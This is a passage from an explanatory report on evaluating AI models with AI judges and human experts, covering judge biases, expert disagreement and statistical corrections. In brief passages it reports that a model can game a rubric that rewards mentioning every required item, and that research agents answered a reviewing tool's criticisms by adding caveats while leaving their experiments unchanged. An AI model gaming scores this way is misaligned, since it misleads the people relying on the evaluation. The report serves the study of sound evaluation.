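That conclusion may be too strong for safety. The clinicians gave all nine AI models average safety scores between 4.46 and 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance. When scores are this close, small errors can change the responders' order, and consistency will be low even if the judge is reasonably accurate. The estimates are also very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for GPT-4o as a judge of safety runs from 0.12 to 0.86. The study gives good reason not to rely on these judges for safety, but it cannot show how bad they are at judging it.

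The high figures also need caution because they concern averages over 1,000 conversations. On individual replies, the judges' guidance scores typically differed from the clinicians' by about a point on the five-point scale. A judge with this much error could help a developer compare models but still be a poor way to decide whether a particular reply is fit to send to a patient.

### Order, length and family

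Some errors by AI judges depend on features of an answer unrelated to its quality. Dev and colleagues list three that earlier research had found: a preference for answers in a certain position, for long answers, and for the judge's own answers.

An AI judge choosing the better of two answers may favour whichever comes first. Scoring one answer at a time avoids this bias. Alternatively, the evaluator can show each pair in both orders and count a win only when the same answer wins twice. This doubles the number of calls, so at the one cent per call in Saha and colleagues' example, 10,000 comparisons would cost $200 instead of $100.

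Length bias is harder to correct, because a longer answer may be more complete. Penalising all long answers would create the opposite bias. A fairer check is whether the judge scores long answers higher than experts do, and by how much. Rubrics can also reward length even when the judge applies them correctly. If a rubric gives a point for each of 22 required items and deducts none for errors, a model can raise its score by mentioning everything that might be relevant.

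A judge's preference for its own answers may extend to other models from the same company, which often share training methods and data. A high score for one of these models does not prove bias, since its answer may be better. The evaluator has to check whether the judge's scores exceed experts' scores by more for its own family than for other models. Reese and colleagues avoided the issue by choosing judges from different families than the chatbots they tested. Badawi and colleagues left out each judge's scores for one of the ten responders. However, two of the responders were OpenAI models, so both OpenAI judges still scored an OpenAI model. Neither study measured how large the effect would have been.

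A judge can favour related models without recognising them. If it has no answer key and marks answers correct when they match its own, a model gets credit for sharing the judge's mistakes and loses points for avoiding them. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how severe this bias can be. Suppose a judge gets 84 of 100 questions right, and each question has two possible answers. A model that gets the same 84 right and 6 others has a true score of 90, but its 10 mistakes all match the judge's, so the judge gives it 94. A second model gets those 84 right and 14 others, for a true score of 98. It shares only 2 mistakes with the judge, so it receives 86. The judge ranks the better model lower, and would do the same for any two models of different accuracy that both get right every question it does.

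Real models are less orderly, but the effect persists. When Dorner and colleagues scored ten leading models on MMLU against Llama-3 70B's answers, the ranking changed a lot, even though Llama answers 79 percent of the questions correctly.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Evaluators often justify an AI judge by reporting how often it agrees with experts. Kim objects that agreement cannot show that the judge and the experts are scoring the same construct. A judge that rewards length might pass the same essays as an expert because good essays tend to be long, but it would wrongly pass long, bad essays from a new model.

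Agreement also says little about the size of a judge's bias. Suppose that experts and a judge each mark answers as pass or fail. Let f₊ be the share of answers that the judge passes and the experts fail, and f₋ the share that the judge fails and the experts pass. The rate of agreement r and the bias in the model's average score are then

r = 1 − (f₊ + f₋) and bias = f₊ − f₋.

An agreement rate measures how often scores are right, regardless of the direction of the errors. Dorner and colleagues prove that if all the errors go the same way, an agreement rate of r allows a bias as large as 1 − r, upwards or downwards. At 85 percent agreement, a model with a true score of 60 could receive 75, while a model with a true score of 80 could receive 65. Without further assumptions, only models more than 2(1 − r) apart, or 30 points in this example, can be ranked safely. The best models often differ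 by a few points at most, and Dorner and colleagues calculate that ranking them safely on agreement alone would require an agreement rate above 99 percent for every model.

This is a worst case, and the effect is usually smaller for three reasons. First, errors in opposite directions cancel. If a judge wrongly passes 8 answers in 100 and wrongly fails 7, agreement is 85 percent but the bias is only 1 point. Second, a bias that is the same for every model leaves the ranking unchanged. In Badawi and colleagues' study, GPT-4o scored guidance 0.77 points too high on average but still ranked the responders with a consistency of 0.85. Third, a model with a true score of 95 can gain at most 5 points from a lenient judge, because only 5 percent of its answers should fail.

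An evaluator cannot assume that these conditions hold. Dorner and colleagues note that on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, AI judges agreed with experts 85 percent of the time but did not consistently preserve the order of the best models. METR's results for GPT-5 show that software tests can also be more lenient towards one model than another. It would therefore help if studies reported wrong passes and wrong fails separately for each model.

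Even this takes many expert scores when models perform similarly. If the judge disagrees with experts on 15 percent of 200 answers from one model, the estimate of the judge's bias has a standard error of up to 2.7 points, as large as many of the gaps between leading models. Evaluators can use such estimates to correct a judge's scores, but Dorner and colleagues prove that the correction at most halves the number of expert scores needed when the judge is no more accurate than the model it scores.

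### Whether checking is easier than doing

Defenders of AI judges can reply that scoring an answer is often easier than producing it. A person who could not design a biology experiment may still be able to check whether a plan includes the six controls on an expert's list. The judge that reversed the ranking above had to rely on its own answers, but a good rubric supplies an expert's knowledge. A judge with such a rubric may be more accurate at scoring answers than the tested model is at writing them.

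RAND's biology results partly support this. GPT-4.1's scores were within 12 percent of the experts' on average. But research assistants using the same rubrics were off by 18.7 percent, so people, at least, still need background knowledge even with a rubric. The perfect agreement on whether a chatbot suggested professional help supports it more strongly. Anyone can see whether a reply contains a referral, and the clinicians had already decided that it should.

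The reply works less well when a criterion requires expertise that it doesn't spell out. Badawi and colleagues defined safety as following mental-health guidelines and avoiding harmful suggestions, which a judge can apply only if it knows the guidelines and can foresee the harm. More specific criteria might help. On VERA-MH, a mental-health safety test, an AI judge's agreement with clinicians was 0.81. But the low agreement on whether a response embellishes a delusion shows that even a specific yes-or-no question can require difficult judgement.

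Like software tests, a rubric can leave out what matters most. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on prolonged exposure therapy, in which a patient deliberately revisits a traumatic memory with a therapist's support. A panel of three AI judges gave all four models at least 0.91 out of 1 for acknowledging what the patient had said. But three of the models scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness in the most severe cases, because they comforted patients or offered crisis contacts when the treatment requires the patient to stay with the memory. If the rubric had covered only warmth and acknowledgement, these models would have been rated nearly perfect, however many AI judges were used.

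The low scores also came from AI judges, so clinicians would have to confirm how serious the failures were. But the rubric's writers had to know the therapy to recognise that a comforting reply could be a failure and include that as a criterion. An AI judge can then apply the criterion to thousands of replies, provided experts can agree on what counts as appropriate.

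## Scoring by experts

Experts can notice faults that nobody thought to put in a rubric. Fatyanosa, Erliana and colleagues (2026), in *IndoNutriQA*, tested AI models on questions about the nutrition of Indonesian hospital patients, then had a dietitian and two nutritionists review 50 of the answers. In optional comments, the reviewers pointed out omissions in 18 answers, which they rated 2.5 out of 5 for safety on average. In two answers, a model claimed that a patient had been losing weight, although the record contained no weight history. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave these answers 4 out of 5 for factuality and 5 for safety.

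The experts had an advantage over the judge partly because they could see the patient's diagnosis and body measurements, while the judge saw only the model's answer and a reference answer. Giving the judge the patient's record would be an easy first improvement.

The experts' comments also mentioned faults that their scores did not reflect. They complained when a model repeated itself or left stray formatting in an answer, but their average scores were still above 4 on every scale. An evaluator who keeps only the scores loses some of what the experts noticed.

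### Open-ended research

Rubrics for original research are harder still to write, because nobody knows in advance what a good result will look like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used graders who had already spent months on the same problem. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and graphics processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

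The agents did all the engineering, including searching the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the harness. But the authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One author objected that an agent had tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. A benchmark that scored only whether the experiments ran would not have detected this problem.

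AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the experts, and the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. But the tool listed the fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. The experts seem to have helped mainly by judging which flaws mattered. Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether the AI reviewers can recognise good research, since a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected these two papers.

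Two papers are a very small sample. The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions, so the result probably does not depend on one model or harness. A larger study would be expensive because each paper takes an expert days to review.

Blind review by a conference would remove some of these biases but add noise. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

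### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Evaluators often treat expert scores as the truth and check cheaper scores against them. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in mental health. Three certified psychiatrists discussed the rubric and practised on examples for 90 minutes, then independently scored 360 replies from four AI models to invented user messages. They rated eight qualities from 1 to 5.

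Their agreement was poor on every quality. Jafari and colleagues measured it with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between replies. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries, which covers how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI system, to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging several raters helps. If one rater's reliability is ρ, the average of k raters has reliability

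kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For three psychiatrists, this gives 0.22 for boundaries and 0.56 for active listening. Reaching 0.75, which the study counts as excellent, would take about 32 psychiatrists for boundaries and 8 for active listening.

On another measure, Krippendorff's alpha, agreement on boundaries was −0.203, or worse than chance. Alpha is

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement between scores for the same reply and Dₑ is the disagreement between scores drawn at random from all the ratings. Suppose one psychiatrist gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2. Two scores for the same reply would always differ by 2 points, but two scores drawn at random would match about half the time, so alpha would be close to −1.

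Similarly, on boundaries, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while another averaged 3.8. The negative figure probably reflects different standards rather than opposite rankings of the replies. Strictness alone would not have changed the ranking of the models, but a rater who gives nearly every reply the same score provides almost no information about which reply is better.

Raters disagreed most on some of the most dangerous subjects. The average deviation between raters was about 0.60 points for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention-deficit disorder. The gap between suicide and attention-deficit disorder is unlikely to be due to chance, though it is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

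### Why the psychiatrists disagreed

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. The first looked mainly at whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly generous to replies that could not. The second cared most about whether the user would seek help, and so marked down safe but cold replies. The third emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which an AI system usually cannot know. The third also gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply explicitly said it came from an AI and not a professional, whereas the first was satisfied if a reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

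Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent clinical philosophies, and that averaging them produces a score that may match nobody's judgment. They doubt that more training or discussion would help. One psychiatrist told them that there is no objective test, like a blood test, for whether a response is good.

This conclusion seems too strong for boundaries. A rubric could ask separately whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both answers, even if they disagreed about which of the two a reply must include. The conclusion is more convincing when raters have to imagine the user, because the same reply may help one patient and harm another, and raters would not know which patient they were scoring for even if the rubric were worded more precisely.

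Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how common each view is, or whether their scores reflect different philosophies or just personal habits. All three trained in the United States, and Jafari and colleagues chose them partly for their different backgrounds, which may have increased the disagreement. No psychiatrist scored the same reply twice, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from inconsistency in each psychiatrist's own scoring. Jafari and colleagues reasonably present the study as proof that serious expert disagreement can occur, and call for more panels to test how often it does.

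### What an AI judge inherits

The experts in *IndoNutriQA* agreed well on some qualities of the 50 answers but hardly at all on safety. The table shows their agreement as weighted kappa.

| Raters compared | Factuality | Completeness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the experts | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini and the experts' average | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

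The three experts' mean safety scores were 3.88, 4.66 and 2.94 out of 5. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had a mean of 4.92, which was 0.26 points above the most lenient expert's and almost 2 points above the strictest's. An evaluator who had hired only the most lenient expert might therefore have accepted a judge's average that they would have rejected had they hired only the strictest.

Correcting the judge's scores does not solve this problem. Subtracting the average amount by which they exceed one expert's scores would reproduce that expert's standard, and a different expert would require a different correction.

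Noisy expert scores can also make a good judge look bad. If only a quarter of the variation in the experts' scores reflects real differences between answers, a judge that measured those differences perfectly would still have a correlation of at most √0.25, or 0.5, with the experts. Averaging several experts' scores raises this limit, which may be why Claude Haiku agreed better with the average than two experts agreed with each other, though with 50 answers the higher agreement could also be due to chance. Fatyanosa and colleagues treat both judges' safety scores as unvalidated.

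Even the reference answers, which nutritionists had written, contained mistakes. The three experts questioned 3 of the 50, or 5 if their written comments count. In one answer, the percentages of energy from different nutrients did not add up to 100.

### Preferred answers and safe answers

Experts can choose which of two answers they prefer more quickly than they can score both on every safety criterion. Comparing answers also avoids differences between strict and lenient scorers, because each expert applies the same standard to both answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the preferred answers were also safer. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries made 26,804 blind comparisons of answers from 13 models. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, with negative scores for answers that were misleading, unsafe or otherwise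 unacceptable.

The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, received negative scores for harmlessness in 18.0 percent of ratings. The runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received them in 7.2 percent. Across the twelve models with published figures, preference rank was almost uncorrelated with the failure rate (a rank correlation of about 0.06). A chart in the paper gives −0.64, which does not match the paper's table. The models also answered different sets of questions, and some had more of the difficult tasks with medical images, so these figures are weak evidence about preference itself.

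Comparisons are more informative when the same clinician both chose an answer and scored the pair. There were about 5,160 such comparisons for each criterion.

| Score of the preferred answer | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the other answer's | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

When clinicians saw a difference in harmlessness, they preferred the safer answer 93 percent of the time (54.0 of the 58.0 percent of comparisons). Preference is therefore a better indicator of safety than the paper's title suggests, although clinicians may have adjusted their scores to fit their choices. In the other 42 percent of comparisons, clinicians rated the two answers equally harmless and chose between them for other reasons. In 19.8 percent of comparisons, the preferred answer had no advantage on any safety criterion.

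Length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Elhassan and colleagues call the first three surface features. That label is debatable for completeness, since an incomplete medical answer may leave out the most important warning.

A more basic limitation is that preferences are relative. If both answers are dangerous, one of them still wins, so a model can lead the ranking without being safe enough to use. Preferences are a reasonable way to choose between answers that have already passed a safety check, but an evaluator needs absolute scores to claim that a model is safe. A developer who wants to keep most of the speed of comparing answers could ask experts for both a preference and a yes-or-no verdict on whether each answer is safe.

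### More answers or more raters

An evaluator who can afford 1,000 expert scores could have one expert score each of 1,000 answers, or ten experts score each of 100. Suppose the aim is to estimate a model's average score. Let σₐ² be the variance between answers, σₑ² the variance between experts scoring the same answer, N the number of answers and K the number of experts per answer. If different experts score different answers, the average has the variance

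(σₐ² + σₑ²/K)/N = (K·σₐ² + σₑ²)/(N·K).

For a fixed number of scores N·K, this is smallest when K = 1, just as new tasks improve an estimate of an agent's average success more than repeated runs do. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found in practice that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

This assumes that extra answers are free. If each one costs c to obtain, including writing the task and running the model, and each expert score costs g, the best number of experts per answer is

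K = (σₑ/σₐ)·√(c/g).

If the variances are equal, a task costs $500 and each expert's score costs $50, then K, the number of experts who should score each task, is about 3. If the task is a reused question that costs $5, one expert is enough.

The formula also assumes a large pool of experts, because scoring more answers does not average out the individual standards of a few people. Having twenty experts score 50 answers each is better than having one score 1,000, and the scoring costs the same. When comparing models, each expert should score every model's answer to the same task, so that the expert's strictness affects all the models equally.

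Evaluators need more experts per answer when they want to know how opinions vary. If 20 percent of qualified people would call a reply harmful, a panel of five would include none of them 33 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for a panel of ten and about 1 percent for twenty.

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes a Google Research framework for making this choice, based on the simulation study *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). The simulator used real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs. It compared two AI models known to differ, and checked which combinations of items and raters detected the difference reliably. The combinations ranged from 100 to 50,000 items and from 1 to 500 raters per item.

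Adding items helped most when the target was the majority's verdict on each item, while adding raters helped most when it was the full range of opinion. Korn and Welty say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that more than ten are often needed, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough with the right balance of items and raters. An earlier study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make better use of a fixed budget.

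These numbers come from ordinary people rating short texts, so they may not apply to specialists. The total may also be too low, since *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for individual raters' habits increases the budget needed. Ten psychiatrists could score 1,000 short replies in about a day, but ten reviews of every AI-written research paper would take months of expert time.

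### Handling disagreement

Evaluators need to know why experts disagree before trying to reduce the disagreement. They can ask experts to explain their scores on the most disputed answers and to rescore a few answers some weeks later. If experts contradict their own earlier scores, the problem is probably carelessness or an unclear scale, which a debate about principles will not fix.

A tighter rubric is the right remedy when experts read the same words differently. The psychiatrists disagreed partly because "boundaries" could mean an explicit statement or an implied one. Splitting such a criterion into observable questions should improve agreement, but someone still has to decide which of them a safe reply must satisfy. Making the rubric more precise also risks dropping whatever is hard to define, such as whether a reply would discourage the user from seeking help.

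Training helps when raters use the scale inconsistently or miss faults they would recognise if someone pointed them out. Evaluators should test its effect by having the experts score new answers separately. Otherwise, agreement may rise only because the group has learned to follow its most confident member, a risk Jafari and colleagues associate with long calibration sessions.

Adjudication, in which experts discuss a disputed score or a senior expert settles it, suits questions whose answers can be checked. Clear examples are the nutrient percentages that did not add up to 100 and the GPQA questions on which specialists had made demonstrable mistakes. Adjudication is less suitable when experts understand each other and still disagree about which risk matters more, because a single label then hides the fact that some qualified people would reject it.

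In such cases, evaluators should report the disagreement as a finding. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start scoring, then publishing the scores separately for each approach. A crisis hotline could give more weight to experts whose priorities match its own. A developer could have a person review the kinds of reply on which experts differ most.

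When experts' scores are used to decide whether to release a product, the rule for combining them can matter as much as the scores. Suppose three experts each wrongly flag 10 percent of safe replies, independently. A rule that rejects a reply if any expert flags it would reject 27 percent of safe replies, while a majority rule would reject about 3 percent. But the majority rule would also pass a dangerous reply that only one expert flagged, so the choice depends on how much worse that mistake would be than rejecting a safe reply.

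## Combining a few expert scores with many automated ones

Evaluators usually check an AI judge's agreement with experts on some answers and then let it score the rest. Kim points out that they then discard the expert scores, which are the best data they have. She proposes using both kinds of score in the final estimate. The judge scores every answer, experts score a random sample of them, and the differences between the judge's and experts' scores on that sample show how far to correct the judge's average.

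### Correcting the judge's average

Let J be the judge's score for an answer and E the expert's score. The judge scores all N answers and experts score n of them. The simplest corrected estimate is

(mean of J over all N answers) + (mean of E − J over the n answers that experts scored).

Suppose a chatbot has written 10,000 answers, and experts would accept 60 percent of them if they had time to read them all. An automated judge passes 90 percent of the acceptable answers but also 30 percent of the unacceptable ones, so it passes 66 percent overall. Experts score 100 answers chosen at random and accept 61, while the judge passes 68 of the same 100. The experts' rate is 7 points lower, so the corrected estimate is 66 − 7 = 59 percent.

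Over many random samples, the mean of E − J averages out to the true gap between the experts and the judge, which is −6 points here. Adding that gap to the judge's average gives the experts' average. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it can be wrong in any one sample but does not tend to be too high or too low. This holds however bad the judge is, though a judge that scored at random would make the estimate noisier.

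The method requires experts to score a random sample of answers. If they score whichever answers are quickest to read, the judge may be more accurate on those than on the rest, and the correction will probably be too small.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to survey sampling, where textbooks since the 1970s have explained how to combine a cheap measure of a whole population with an expensive measure of a sample. In 2018, Arun Chaganty, Stephen Mussmann and Percy Liang applied this method to automatic scores for generated text. According to Dorner and colleagues, it made human scores only about 10 percent more efficient, because the automatic scores of the time were poor. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors developed the method into a general statistical framework and called it prediction-powered inference, the name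 most AI researchers now use.

A later version adjusts how much weight the judge gets. In the example, the judge passed 68 percent of the sample but only 66 percent of all the answers, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average. The simple estimate therefore lowers the experts' 61 percent by the full 2 points. But this judge makes many mistakes, so a difference of 2 points in its scores predicts a smaller difference in the experts' scores. The tuned estimate is

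(mean of E in the sample) + λ × (mean of J over all answers − mean of J in the sample),

where λ = 1 gives the simple estimate and λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best λ here is about 0.64, which gives 59.7 percent. With 100 expert scores, the standard error is 4.9 points for the experts alone, 4.2 for the simple correction and 3.8 for the tuned one. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same few expert scores, which adds some noise.

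Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested these methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. For each of three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and another model, they revealed a random 10 percent of the human votes and estimated how often people preferred Claude. They repeated this 1,000 times with each of two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. The 90 percent intervals based on the judge alone were sometimes reliable by luck, but in three of the six pairings of judge and comparison set they never contained the true figure. The tuned correction's intervals contained it about 90 percent of the time.

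Those intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. The usual formula, applied to the 41 to 49 revealed votes alone, would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points. The correction removed the judges' bias, but in this test the judges do not seem to have reduced the number of human votes needed. The judges were not much better than chance at predicting which answer people would prefer. For the comparisons with Qwen3-235B, for example, GPT-5.2 agreed with 64 percent of the votes for Claude and 50 percent of the votes against it.

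Chen and colleagues also tried the Rogan–Gladen method, an older correction from epidemiology that estimates the judge's two error rates and uses them to correct its pass rate. The method divides by the amount by which the judge beats chance, which is 0.64 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.14 with the figures above, so a one-point error in the judge's pass rate becomes an error of about seven points in the result. Its intervals were 76 to 96 points wide on a 100-point scale, which made them almost useless.

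### How many expert scores are needed

Kim derives a formula for planning such a study. If experts score a share π = n/N of the answers, then

N/n* = 1 + ((1 − π)/π)(1 − ρ²).

Here n* is the number of expert scores that would give the same precision without a judge. The squared correlation ρ² measures how well the judge's scores predict the experts' scores, from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfectly). Rearranging the formula shows where the error comes from:

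1/n* = ρ²/N + (1 − ρ²)/n.

The judge can predict a share ρ² of the variation in expert scores. Having the judge score more answers reduces the error from that share, but only more expert scores can reduce the rest. Additional judge scores therefore help less and less, and n can never fall below n*(1 − ρ²).

In Kim's example, an evaluator wants the precision of 200 expert scores and has a judge with ρ² = 0.7. The evaluator would need 93 expert scores with 400 judge scores, or about 65 with 2,000. More judge scores could not reduce the number below 60. If ρ² were only 0.1, the minimum would be 180, so the judge would hardly be worth using.

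A ρ² of 0.7 is hard to reach. It requires 92 percent agreement with the experts when scores are pass-or-fail, half the answers are acceptable, and the judge is equally likely to err in either direction. The judge in the chatbot example agrees with the experts on 82 percent of answers and has a ρ² of 0.39. Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa of 0.75 on replies to people with psychosis, one of the better results in earlier sections, corresponds to a ρ² of about 0.56 if Gemini and the human raters failed the same share of replies. Disagreement among experts lowers ρ² further.

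The evaluator also has to estimate ρ² before starting, usually from a pilot study. A pilot with 30 answers scored by both the judge and an expert might give an estimate of 0.7 when the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.85. If the evaluator plans for 0.7 and collects 65 expert scores, but ρ² is really 0.5, the result has the precision of about 126 expert scores instead of 200. The final estimate is still unbiased, and its margin of error will usually be wider to reflect the lost precision. This makes the method safer than replacing experts altogether, where a poor judge produces a wrong answer with a narrow margin of error.

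### The cheapest mix

Kim's formula does not include prices, but adding them gives the cheapest share of answers to send to experts. The calculation that follows is not in her paper. Let c_a be the price of a judge's score and c_h the price of an expert's. The total cost is N(c_a + πc_h), and the formula says that N must equal n*(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/π). Multiplying the two gives

cost = n* × [ρ²c_a + (1 − ρ²)c_h + (1 − ρ²)c_a/π + ρ²c_hπ].

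Only the last two terms depend on π. The first of them falls as π rises, because a larger expert share means that fewer answers need a judge's score, while the second rises because experts cost money. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

π = √(c_a(1 − ρ²)/(c_hρ²)).

The table applies this to the earlier prices of $0.01 for a judge's score and $5 for an expert's. The target is the precision that 200 expert scores would give without a judge, at a cost of $1,000.

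| ρ² | Share sent to experts | Expert scores | Judge scores | Cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.9% | 164 | 1,829 | $836 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 104 | 2,336 | $546 | 45% |
| 0.7 | 2.9% | 64 | 2,189 | $342 | 66% |
| 0.9 | 1.5% | 23 | 1,522 | $129 | 87% |

An expert's score costs 500 times as much as a judge's, but using a judge with ρ² = 0.5 cuts the total cost by less than half. Nearly all the money still goes to experts, so a more accurate judge could save much more than a cheaper one. Making the judge free at ρ² = 0.5 would reduce the cost from $546 to $500, while raising ρ² to 0.7 would reduce it to $342. The more accurate judge would be worth using even if it cost several times as much per call.

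Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) had already derived a similar rule in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, using the judge's average squared error instead of its correlation with the experts. The two rules give the same share if the evaluator first rescales the judge's scores to predict the experts' as well as possible. Rescaling matters for a judge that ranks answers well but scores them all two points too high, because its large squared error might otherwise lead the evaluator to ignore it. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that experts should score everything if the judge's squared error is nearly as large as the variance of the expert scores.

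Both rules assume that unscored answers are free and plentiful. If each new answer costs 50 cents to produce, that cost must be added to the price of the judge's score. At ρ² = 0.5, the best expert share then rises to 32 percent and the saving falls to 21 percent. If the answers come from agent runs at $10 each, experts who charge $5 per answer should score every run, because expert scoring is the cheaper and more informative step.

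### The factor-of-two limit

These savings depend on ρ², which Dorner and colleagues prove is limited in the case evaluators often care about most, when a new model may be better than the judge. If the judge agrees with the experts at least 50 percent of the time, but no more often than the tested model succeeds, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. The best possible unbiased correction makes each expert score worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) expert scores without the judge, so the judge can at most halve the number of expert scores an evaluator needs.

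Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge also scores 90 of the 100 correctly. In the most favourable case, the judge catches all 10 wrong answers and its 10 mistakes are all rejections of good ones. Only half of its rejections are then correct, and ρ² is 0.44, so each expert score is worth 1.8. If the judge instead misses 5 wrong answers and rejects 5 good ones, it still agrees with experts 90 percent of the time, but ρ² falls to 0.20 and each expert score is worth only 1.25. As models improve and failures become rarer, a judge needs to be more and more accurate for its rejections to identify real failures.

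An automated judge can agree closely with experts without reducing the number of expert scores an evaluator needs. If a model succeeds 95 percent of the time and the judge rejects a random 5 percent of its answers, the judge agrees with the experts on 90.5 percent of answers and its average is exactly right. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers failed, so the evaluator needs as many expert scores to confirm that average as they would without the judge.

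The theorem assumes that experts and the judge both give pass-or-fail scores, that there is only one judge, that experts score a simple random sample, and that the correction ignores the content of the questions. Its main assumption is that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, so a model that is better than the judge at the task also answers correctly more often than the judge grades those answers correctly. Where checking is much easier, such as checking whether a reply recommends professional help, the judge can be more accurate than the tested model, and the limit of 2 does not apply. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 4. With pass-or-fail scores, Kim's example with ρ² = 0.7 would need a judge more accurate than the tested model.

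Dorner and colleagues tested how close real judges come to the ceiling. On MMLU, they used one model's answers as the key for scoring others, then calculated the best possible saving from the correlation between these scores and the correct ones. With the judge's scores added, each correct score was worth less than two used alone, and often much less, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama-2 7B. The value stayed below two even in cases where the judge was somewhat better than the model it scored. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 predicted experts' preferences between answers, the value approached two for some models but never reached it. They also report that earlier studies of such corrections rarely found a gain above 50 percent.

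A judge can provide more information by reporting how confident it is. Dorner and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1 405B as the judge, using the probability it gave to each answer on MMLU instead of a pass or fail. The gain increased for every model they tested. It slightly exceeded a factor of two for Llama-3 70B, which was 5 percent less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge. They prove that a version of the limit also holds for graded scores in prediction-powered inference.

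These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, but the proof concerns only the judge's accuracy relative to the tested model, so it still applies when newer judges score equally new models. Newer judges should save more expert scoring when the tested models are older or smaller, which could still be very useful to a company choosing a cheap model for routine work.

### Choosing which answers experts score

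An evaluator can also use the judge's scores before any expert starts work. The procedure, called stratified sampling, has four steps:

1. Sort all the answers by the judge's score and divide them into groups, for example ten.
2. Draw a random sample from each group in proportion to its size.
3. Have experts score the sampled answers.
4. Average the expert scores within each group, then combine the averages according to group size.

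The judge's scores are used only to group the answers and never enter the final average, so they cannot bias it. Grouping also prevents the sample from containing, by chance, too many answers that the judge rated good or too many that it rated bad. In the chatbot example, experts would score 66 of the answers that the judge passed and 34 of those it failed. The standard error is 3.8 points, the same as for the tuned correction, because both methods remove the same part of the error.

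Liu and colleagues tested how much correction adds to this kind of sampling. They used three datasets of human preferences between answers, and one in which people had checked whether answers from 19 question-answering systems were supported by their sources. They had all the human scores, so they could reveal only a quarter and compare each estimate with the true average. On the preference data, grouping answers by judge score reduced the squared error by 7 to 38 percent compared with sampling without these groups. Even the best possible linear correction then reduced it by only a further 1.00 to 5.27 percent across both kinds of data. When they shuffled the judge's scores at random, grouping no longer helped, which suggests that the benefit came from the information in the scores.

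The correction added little to grouping because answers within a group already had similar judge scores. With a single group, it reduced the squared error on the preference data by about 5 to 38 percent. An evaluator who has already drawn a simple random sample should therefore still apply the correction, while one who can plan ahead gets most of the benefit from grouping. Liu and colleagues suggest five to ten groups, or fewer when there is little money for expert scores. When 100 human scores were divided among 40 groups in one dataset, 30 groups received only two scores each, and using 20 groups gave a smaller error.

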